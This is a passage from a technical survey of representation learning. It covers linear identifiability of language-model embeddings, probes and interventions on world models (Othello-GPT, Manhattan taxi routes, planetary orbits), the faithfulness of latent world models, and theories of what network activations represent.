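Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under one condition, invertible linear maps are the only freedom left. Suppose two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have embeddings of the same length and assign the same probabilities after every text. Compare the probabilities of two tokens by taking the logarithm of their ratio. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both tokens, so it cancels, which leaves

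(g(left) − g(rest))·f(x) = (g′(left) − g′(rest))·f′(x).

Every further pair of tokens gives another equation of this form. Collect M pairs and put their difference vectors into the columns of two square matrices, L for the first network and L′ for the second. The equations then read Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = Bf′(x), with B = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ.

The matrix B does not depend on x, so a single linear map translates one network's embeddings into the other's for every possible text.

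The three-token example shows why the matrices must be invertible. The log ratios of the probabilities of "left" and "right" to that of "rest" are 2 and 1, which are the two coordinates of f(x). If we delete "right" from the vocabulary, only the first ratio remains, and the second coordinate could be anything. The diversity condition rules this out by requiring both the differences between token vectors and the embeddings to span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 tokens.

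GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of roughly a thousand numbers, so it has far more tokens than the condition needs. Having enough tokens is not sufficient, since all 50,000 vectors could in principle lie in one plane. But Roeder and colleagues point out that vectors with random starting values have zero probability of lining up like this. In one test, they trained two small word-prediction networks with two-dimensional embeddings on the same corpus. The two sets of embeddings looked different, but they almost matched after a linear map was fitted from one to the other.

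This is much more than nonlinear ICA could guarantee for unstructured images. The difference arises because the network is designed to end in a dot product, which rules out every nonlinear recoding of the embedding.

### Directions with no effect on the predictions

Developers train models of different sizes, and some models do not use every dimension they have. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops both the diversity condition and the requirement that embeddings have the same number of dimensions. Suppose the embedding has three coordinates but the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third coordinate then adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cannot change a prediction. One copy of the log model could store the pendulum's angle in that coordinate, and another could store the number of commas in the entry.

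Marconato and colleagues separate the part of the embedding that affects predictions from the rest, and call the number of dimensions in that part the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and an invertible linear map relates these parts of their embeddings, with a matching map for the token vectors. The rest of the embeddings can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

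The result also shows which findings about one model carry over to others. Suppose someone adds the question "Is the weight on the left?" to the end of a log, and the model answers yes or no. In some models, a linear formula can compute the probabilities of the two answers from the embedding of the log without the question. If the formula uses only directions that affect predictions, then every model with the same next-token probabilities has such a formula. The paper's title refers to the fact that either all of these models have the property or none do.

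Next-word prediction only partly determines which directions in a model are parallel. In many language models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the directions that affect the model's predictions, two such vectors are parallel exactly when the log ratio of the probabilities of "easiest" and "easy" stays proportional to that of "luckiest" and "lucky" across all texts. This condition doesn't involve meaning, so pairs of random character strings could satisfy it too.

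The unused directions become a practical problem when a system feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing a word and reading it. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfect next-token predictor's state can drift in directions that don't affect the next token. A chain of such states can therefore drift even when the model predicts words well.

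All these theorems assume that two models make identical predictions, which no two trained models do. Even with unlimited data, a model with a softmax output cannot match the distribution of real text exactly, because it gives every token a nonzero probability, and some continuations never occur in real text.

### Nearly identical predictions

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that two models can make nearly identical predictions by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, without having nearly equivalent embeddings. For a given text, the KL divergence from one model to another is the average of log(p/p′) over possible next tokens, weighted by p, where p and p′ are the probabilities the first and second models give each token. If p is the true distribution of text, the divergence equals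 the second model's excess training loss.

A small version of their construction fits in two dimensions. Suppose the log also records where each draught comes from, and the next word is "north", "east", "south" or "west". In the first model, the four token vectors have length ρ and point in the directions they would have on a map. In the second model, the vectors for "east" and "south" are swapped. In both models, each text's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the vector of the correct next word.

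No linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second model's. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but texts that should continue with "north" and texts that should continue with "south" have opposite embeddings in the first model and perpendicular ones in the second.

When the correct word is "north", the first model's scores for north, east, south and west are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0. The second model's are ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. With ρ = 3, both give "north" a probability of 91%, but the first gives "east" 4.5% and "south" 0.2%, while the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is 0.13, and by symmetry it is the same for the other three words. With ρ = 10, both models give "north" more than 99.9%, and the divergence is about 0.0005. Lengthening the token vectors makes the two models' predictions almost indistinguishable, even though the embeddings stay the same.

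Nielsen and colleagues' general method for building such pairs is to permute the token vectors and move each embedding along with the vector of its most likely token. In their numerical example, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of embeddings, which is 1 when a linear map relates them perfectly, stayed at or below 0.001. Therefore, if every input in a dataset has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have embeddings that no linear map relates.

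This proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To look for them, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one model, the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters. In a retrained copy, it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

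The resemblance to the construction is striking, but the KL divergence between the two classifiers was not small, at about 1.1. They therefore show that equally good models can arrange their categories differently, but not that models with nearly identical predictions can. The classifiers also had to fit ten categories into two dimensions, while a language model has a thousand or more dimensions. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar embeddings on average.

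### Measures of closeness that guarantee similarity

The swapped models give similar probabilities to the likely word but differ on the unlikely ones. This difference barely affects the KL divergence, which weights each token by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that is also sensitive to unlikely tokens. It rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much the differences between them vary across inputs and across labels. In their numerical example, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell toward zero.

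They prove that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With a thousand dimensions, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0005. Their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to limit the dissimilarity.

The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. Shift each model's scores so that they average zero over the vocabulary, then take the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of scores. For the two compass models this logit distance is √2ρ, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 as the KL divergence shrinks from 0.13 to 0.0005. If the logit distance is d, the mean canonical correlation of the embeddings is at least

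1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's scores in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. A small logit distance therefore does force the embeddings to be nearly linear images of each other, provided the model makes real use of all its dimensions.

If no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ, the KL divergence still bounds d², which is at most (4 log²τ/τ) times the divergence. But with 50,000 tokens the floor cannot be higher than 1/50,000, and at that value the multiplier is about 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues also show that a closely related bound cannot be improved much.

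The choice between KL divergence and logit distance had a large effect in an experiment on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified images of birds into 33 classes and had also learned to encode 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. A linear probe recovered the attributes from the teacher's embeddings with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence matched the teacher at naming the birds, but a probe on their embeddings recovered the attributes with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. For students trained on two versions of the logit distance, probe accuracy was 72% and 75%.

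However, these students did not separate the two measures cleanly, because those trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than those trained on KL divergence itself. Some of the damage may therefore reflect worse optimisation. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models.

For the log model, the problem is that training data barely constrain the probabilities of unlikely words. If "giraffe" never follows "moving" in the log, lowering its probability there from one in a billion to one in a trillion barely affects the training loss. But it lowers the score of "giraffe" by about 7, and the logit distance includes the full change. Other experiments have nevertheless found linear similarity between models trained in the ordinary way. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, perhaps the early phase of training, is responsible.

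### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

So far the comparison has been between one trained model and another. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate this from the comparison between a model and the world. Let f and f′ be the representations from two perfectly trained copies, and let u be the true latent variables. A representation is statistically identifiable, to within an error ε, if for any two such copies some simple map h gives

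‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε.

It is structurally identifiable if for any such copy some simple map h gives

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

Copies can all match one another without matching the truth. Roeder and colleagues' theorem is purely statistical. It does not involve the variable u, and its proof would also work for a corpus of random characters, as long as the diversity condition held.

Nelson and colleagues also extend the statistical result to earlier layers, including the middle ones, where researchers often look for a world model. An early part of the network produces the internal state, and a later part turns that state into an output. If the later part preserves distances and two copies of the network give the same outputs, any two texts must be equally far apart in both copies' internal states. The copies' internal states can then differ only by rotations, reflections and shifts, because no other maps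 preserve all distances. If the later part instead stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the copies still agree up to such a map, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

That error grows quickly. The square root is 0.14 when L is 1% and 0.46 when L is 10%. If the later layers map different internal states to the same output, they shrink some distances to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in real networks, but they argue that common training techniques keep it low.

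They tested the last-layer result on two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The best linear map between the copies' representations left an average mismatch of 13% of the diameter of the representation space, so the representations are clearly related but not interchangeable. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, the mismatch was about 4%.

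To get from statistical to structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues must assume that the world's latents are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances. Their theorem also covers only networks that reconstruct their input perfectly. A white square that slides across a black image meets the distance requirement, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. Written language fits it poorly, because changing "eleven degrees" to "twelve degrees" replaces just as many words as changing it to "forty degrees".

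### Whether prediction recovers human concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a structural claim about language models. They argue that next-token prediction is enough for a model to learn the human-interpretable concepts behind a text. In their account, a set of discrete concepts c generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts.

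The probability of the next token is then Σ p(y | c) p(c | x). A perfectly trained model has the same probabilities, so Liu and colleagues set this sum equal to the softmax formula and solve for the embedding. Under further conditions they obtain

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b,

where the brackets hold one entry for each combination of concepts. Suppose the only concept is which side of the vertical the weight is on. The formula then reduces to a fixed vector times log(p(left | x)/p(right | x)), plus a constant. As the text raises the probability of "left" from 50% to 88% and then to 98%, the log ratio goes from 0 to 2 to 4, and the embedding takes two equal steps along a straight line. This would explain why linear probes work so well, and why adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can change a single concept in its output.

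The formula relies on strong assumptions about how text is written. The first is that the text so far affects the next word only through the concepts. But a writer who has used a name once will probably repeat it, and whether "a" or "an" comes next depends on how the following word sounds. We could keep the assumption by counting such details as concepts, but then the concepts would no longer be especially human-interpretable. If we define the concept as the entire preceding text, the equation for p(x, y) holds automatically, so we can't use the equation alone to distinguish that definition from one in terms of pendulums and sides.

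Liu and colleagues also assume that the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) restates the theorem but requires the text alone to almost determine them. A log that ends before it records which way the weight is moving does not meet this requirement.

The proof also requires that switching between the tokens that satisfy the diversity condition hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts. The words "left" and "right" violate this when the concept is which side the weight is on, so the proof would have to use a thousand or so other tokens that reveal little about the side. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that many different tokens can express one concept.

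Even where the formula holds, it does not give each concept a separate place in the embedding. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and the matrix A compresses that many log-probabilities into perhaps a few thousand numbers. A determines whether anyone can recover a given concept from the embedding.

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data with known concepts. They trained networks to predict one hidden variable from the others. As the theory predicts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately when there were more observed variables. Nobody has a list of the true concepts for real language models, so the researchers tested those models indirectly. They took word pairs that differ in one of 27 binary concepts, such as gender, and computed a direction for each concept from the differences in representation. They also trained a linear classifier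 for each concept on the same pairs. In Llama-2 and Pythia models, each classifier's weights aligned with the direction of its own concept and very little with the directions of the other concepts.

This only weakly supports the theorem. A classifier trained to separate pairs of words tends to align with the difference between their representations regardless of how the text was generated, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The experiment does show that these models encode the 27 distinctions roughly linearly, but it doesn't test whether those distinctions are the variables that generated the training text.

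### A thousand copies of the log model

Suppose the observer mounted the protractor two degrees off, so every entry in the log puts the weight two degrees too far left. An engineer trains a thousand copies of the log model on this log. If the copies predict equally well and meet the diversity condition, their embeddings may agree almost perfectly up to a linear map. Probes trained on the log's figures would read the same angle from every copy, and that angle would be two degrees off. Adding more copies would not reveal the mistake, because their training data would come from the same protractor.

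A short computer program that solved the pendulum's equation could write a log with the same statistics as the observer's, even if no pendulum had ever hung in the laboratory. Roeder and colleagues' theorem depends only on next-token probabilities, so a model trained on the program's log would have the same embeddings, up to a linear map, as a model trained on the observer's log.

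## Whether trained models contain the state of the world they were trained on

The theorems on identifiability mostly apply to perfectly trained models. To find out what an actual network has learned, researchers usually choose a small world whose true state they know at every moment, such as a board game, a street map or a solar system. They train a network on records of that world and then search the network's activations for the state.

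### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal states. For the camera model, they would collect the activations for several thousand frames, record the pendulum's true angle in each, and fit a formula that computes the angle from the activations. The network's weights stay fixed. If the formula also works on new frames, the activations carry information about the angle.

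Recovering the angle this way means little unless the formula is simple, because the pixels of a frame also carry information about the angle, and a large network used as a probe could learn to extract it from them. Many researchers therefore use linear probes and check that the same probe does worse on a copy of the network with random weights. But even a linear probe can recover information that the network never uses.

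An intervention tests whether the network uses a state. For example, an experimenter can reset the camera model's angle unit and check the next predicted frame. Any large disturbance will change the output somehow, so a careful experimenter also tries changes of the same size in random directions. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the state for the task tested, but not that it would use it for another task.

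### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A list of moves does not record the flips, so a reader has to work out what colour a disc is late in the game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. Each game was a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one for each square played, and the network learned to predict the next one. Othello-GPT never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, but the moves it predicted were almost always legal.

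The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with two layers recovered the board with high accuracy. When the researchers altered the network's activations to match a different board, its predictions shifted towards the moves legal on that board.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong quantity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and a white disc does the reverse. No linear formula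 can separate the colours using this number and the turn, but a two-layer probe can combine them. Nanda and colleagues instead trained linear probes on 3.5 million games to read "mine", "yours" and "empty", and these probes recovered the board on 1,000 new games. Adding a vector along a probe's direction to the activations also changed which moves the network predicted.

Later work has supported the finding. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got a linear probe to work even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

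Gurnee and Tegmark looked for something similar in Llama-2, a family of models trained on ordinary text, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They fed in place names and fitted linear probes from the activations to latitude and longitude. They also fitted probes to dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. The probes put names they had not been fitted on roughly where they belonged on a world map or a timeline. A city's location stays the same throughout a text, so these maps are closer to stored facts than to the changing board state in Othello-GPT.

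### Routes through Manhattan

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a world model than they may seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

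"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests that look further ahead than the next step. If two taxi routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after both routes. Routes that end at different intersections allow different continuations, and the distinction test measures how many of those differences the model reproduces.

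Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with random variation in street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, but both shortest-path models failed most of the new tests. The random-walk model scored almost perfectly on the distinction tests but passed only half of the compression tests.

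Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They also tested detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. When they replaced 10% of the turns, only 6% of the routes from the model trained on exact shortest paths remained valid. All of the random-walk model's routes remained valid at that level, but only 51% did when they replaced 75% of the turns. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

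This conclusion was wrong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in its activations. They averaged the activations over all visits to an intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection its own direction. These directions let them read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time at 99.6% of intersections. At intersections held out of the fitting, linear probes also identified the next intersection from the current state and a legal move in 89% of cases.

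In their main intervention, the researchers tried to make the model act as if the taxi were at a different intersection. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but requiring different moves to reach it. After a move that brought the taxi to X, they subtracted X's direction from the activations and added T's. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that leads from T to the destination. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

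The model still made illegal moves because it sometimes lost track of its current intersection. Its more than 4,500 intersection directions occupy a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. Training rides started 9 moves from their goal, but the typical distance in the test used to reconstruct the map was 32. Late in a ride that was still far from its goal, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and the model could make a move that was legal only at another intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The compression test also failed 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they inspected, although in every pair the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes.

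The table shows Vafa and colleagues' scores alongside the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Intersections read reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The original conclusion is therefore much better supported for the two shortest-path models. The model trained on varied shortest paths had the same architecture and size as the random-walk model, so the difference between them comes from the data. Random walks visit streets that efficient drivers avoid, and there were about three times as many random walks as varied shortest paths. As with the simulated arm, what the network learned depended on the movements in its training data.

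### Orbits and forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for a world model by looking at how a network learns something new. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on small sets of examples of some other quantity. In Newtonian mechanics, a solar system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. A network that relied on this state should generalise from a few examples by treating systems in similar states alike. The fine-tuned network instead often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

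The most striking example was gravity. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of this force, then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, one of which, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state as input.

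Othello models also did poorly on this kind of test. A transformer trained to predict moves was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that started from random weights (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at separating different boards (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to group together boards that had the same legal moves. These results are consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, because a network may use the board to choose its next move but fail to use it when it learns to predict something else.

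Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, objected that fine-tuning changes the network whose contents it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a linear probe, without changing the network's weights. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and fine-tuning on this data made speed and distance harder to read from the activations.

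Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in training than it did. In a supernova simulation, where the networks had predicted the next state badly, the linear probe estimated energy with an average error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned to estimate energy during fine-tuning.

The correlation of 0.91 shows that the original network carried a lot of information about force, but it does not show that the network computed orbits from forces. Force depends on distance and mass, so any network that encodes the shape and speed of an orbit will carry some information about force.

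Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, learned more about what such networks encode by changing how they train. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so it started with no information about which bins were close together. A linear probe on the trained token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the network received.

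When a network was given two past positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the parameters of the ellipse with about 0.9. With 100 past positions, the result reversed, with about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. This makes sense, because two nearby positions give a planet's location and velocity, which Newton's law requires, while 100 positions trace out a curve that a network can continue. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately, so choosing the network with the best predictions would have favored one that encoded force less well. Both labels rest on probes, so they are only indirect evidence of how the networks compute their predictions.

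### A faithful model and a successful agent

A network can predict the next moment well and still go wrong over a longer period, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next and errors accumulate. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with video of a simulated pendulum. The baseline network predicted 20 seconds of motion from only two frames, and its typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees. A second network estimated the angle and speed from the same two frames and then applied a learned equation of motion, which reduced the error to about 13 degrees. This network also trained on accelerations and energies from the simulator, so the result does not show that a network would learn mechanics from video alone.

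Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an exact definition of a model that gets this right. Let s_t be the true state at time t, a_t the action, z_t the code that the encoder computes from the observations and actions so far, and F the learned rule of change. The model is faithful if, after some initial number of observations, it meets two conditions:

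- F(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}.
- If two moments have the same code, they also have the same true state.

Under the first condition, predicting the next code gives the same result as waiting for the next observation and encoding it. The second condition rules out an encoder that gives every frame the same code.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency. They encode the start of an episode, apply F for H steps using the recorded actions, and compare the result with the code that the encoder computes from the real observations up to that point. The score is an R², so a faithful model gets 100% at every H, and one that always guesses the average code gets 0%. For the second condition, they use probes to check whether the codes contain the true positions and velocities.

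The researchers tested three systems. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing observations and predicting reward, while TD-MPC2 uses reward without reconstruction. LeWM is a JEPA that uses LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint. It learns only to predict codes, so they added a planner afterwards. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright, to swing up a pole on a moving cart, and to bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. For each task, they trained four copies of each system on the true state and four on images, then measured consistency on 1,000 episodes of random actions.

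DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards when trained on images, even though their predictions soon drifted from what happened. On the cart task, TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps was 97% when it trained on the true state but only 30% when it trained on images. To see how it succeeded despite this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and propose actions, and planned with only its rule of change. Copies trained on the true state still scored about 900 out of 1,000 on the pendulum and cart tasks, while copies trained on images scored only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cart. The removed parts had therefore been making up for the inaccurate predictions.

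LeWM had the opposite problem when it trained on images of the cart. Its consistency after ten steps was 97%, but it earned only 151 points, because swinging the pole up requires planning much further ahead. When it trained on the true state, its consistency was still 99.9% after 30 steps and it earned 757 points. That version was close to faithful, at least over those 30 steps.

Images caused trouble partly because a single frame does not show velocity. Probes recovered positions well in most conditions but had larger errors for velocities, especially in systems trained on images. Supplying the true velocities on the cart task raised TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency from 30% to 81%, but barely changed its reward. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the images with a version of the true state that was scrambled invertibly, so no information was lost. LeWM could still solve the task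 after one layer of scrambling, but not after two. Training did not find a good enough encoder here, even though a theorem may guarantee that the best possible encoder undoes such scrambling.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined one large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks. It received the true state, so it did not have to infer velocity from images. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and consistency after 30 steps was −0.11, with a p-value of 0.56. With only 30 tasks, this result cannot rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. The tasks also differed in other ways, and consistency tended to be lower when the state had more dimensions. The results on individual tasks are more informative, since on most of the tasks with a walking robot, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with a consistency close to zero.

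Random actions could put the systems in situations they would never reach on their own, so the researchers repeated the main tests on episodes in which each system chose its own actions. Higher reward still did not reliably go with greater consistency. They describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that every such system has the same faults.

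### What a general agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It applies to worlds with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. The agent always sees the full state. Its goals are series of sub-goals, such as "reach A, then B", or choices between such series. For every goal whose series have at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

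In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An experimenter can extract the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a push of a certain strength sends a resting pendulum over the top 70% of the time, and the experimenter wants to discover this number by watching an agent. The experimenter asks the agent to push the pendulum 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, either that the pendulum goes over the top at most k times or that it does so more than k times. Each option starts with a different action, so the agent's first action reveals its choice. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 90. It will switch at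 around 70, which gives the experimenter an estimate of 70% without access to the agent's activations.

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, the bound on the error is about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that is only guaranteed half the best possible chance of success. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times P, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that event. When n = 1, the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal at goals for the next step even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

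They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that do not see the full state.

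The theorem does not conflict with the results of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider. Most of their agents learned a single task, and the largest learned 30. A robot rewarded for walking forward never has to bet on whether its left foot will slip more than five times. The theorem does not apply to an agent with such a narrow range of goals.

An agent that did meet the assumptions would not necessarily pass the consistency test either. The theorem is about the agent's whole policy, its full pattern of choices across states and goals, while the consistency test examines one component that engineers built to make predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that other parts of an agent may contain predictive information that this component lacks. A general agent could therefore have a poor "world model" in the engineers' sense even if an experimenter could recover accurate probabilities from its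 choices.

"Contain" also has a weaker meaning in the theorem than in the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. An experimenter could extract an accurate model from a lookup table that lists the best action for every history and goal, even though the table has no activations to probe. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. The extraction method also needs a list of the world's states in advance, because the experimenter has to name them in the goals. The method can recover how likely a push is to send the pendulum over the top, but it cannot identify which internal state, if any, tracks the pendulum.

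## Whether a network's internal workings have one correct reading

Suppose an engineer has one trained copy of the camera model and a record of all its weights and activations. The engineer still has to decide what each part of the computation stands for. Probes and interventions can show that a reading such as "this unit holds the pendulum's angle" fits the network, but they do not rule out other readings that fit equally well.

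### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a full definition, and describes an experiment for each.

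A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition. To test for use, an experimenter alters the activations so that probes become less certain of the angle, while probes for other properties, such as the weight's speed, give nearly the same readings. If the system uses the information, its next predicted frame should get worse in a relevant way. For example, the weight should blur or move, but the wall should not change colour. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the activations, so Harding requires the change to affect every accurate probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She suggests such probes should be linear and no larger than necessary.

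The example of the moth on the lens can also show how to test for misrepresentation. Suppose the probes read twenty degrees left when the true angle is zero. The experimenter shifts the activations until the probes read zero, again without changing other properties. If the predicted frame is now closer to what the camera records next, the activations had misrepresented the angle.

Some properties cannot be separated in this way. The weight's sideways displacement is L sin θ, so on an ordinary swing any change to the encoded angle also changes the encoded displacement. Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. If two properties merely tend to occur together, an experimenter can look for inputs that separate them, as the moth separates the position of the weight from the position of a dark patch in the image.

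*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions are less general because they are relative to a task. It also argues that the conditions tie misrepresentation too closely to failure, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success. For example, if the camera model only had to report which side the weight was on, a state that doubled every angle would always lead to the right answer, and correcting the state would not improve the model's performance.

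### Tens of thousands of readings of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the causal tests that researchers apply. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

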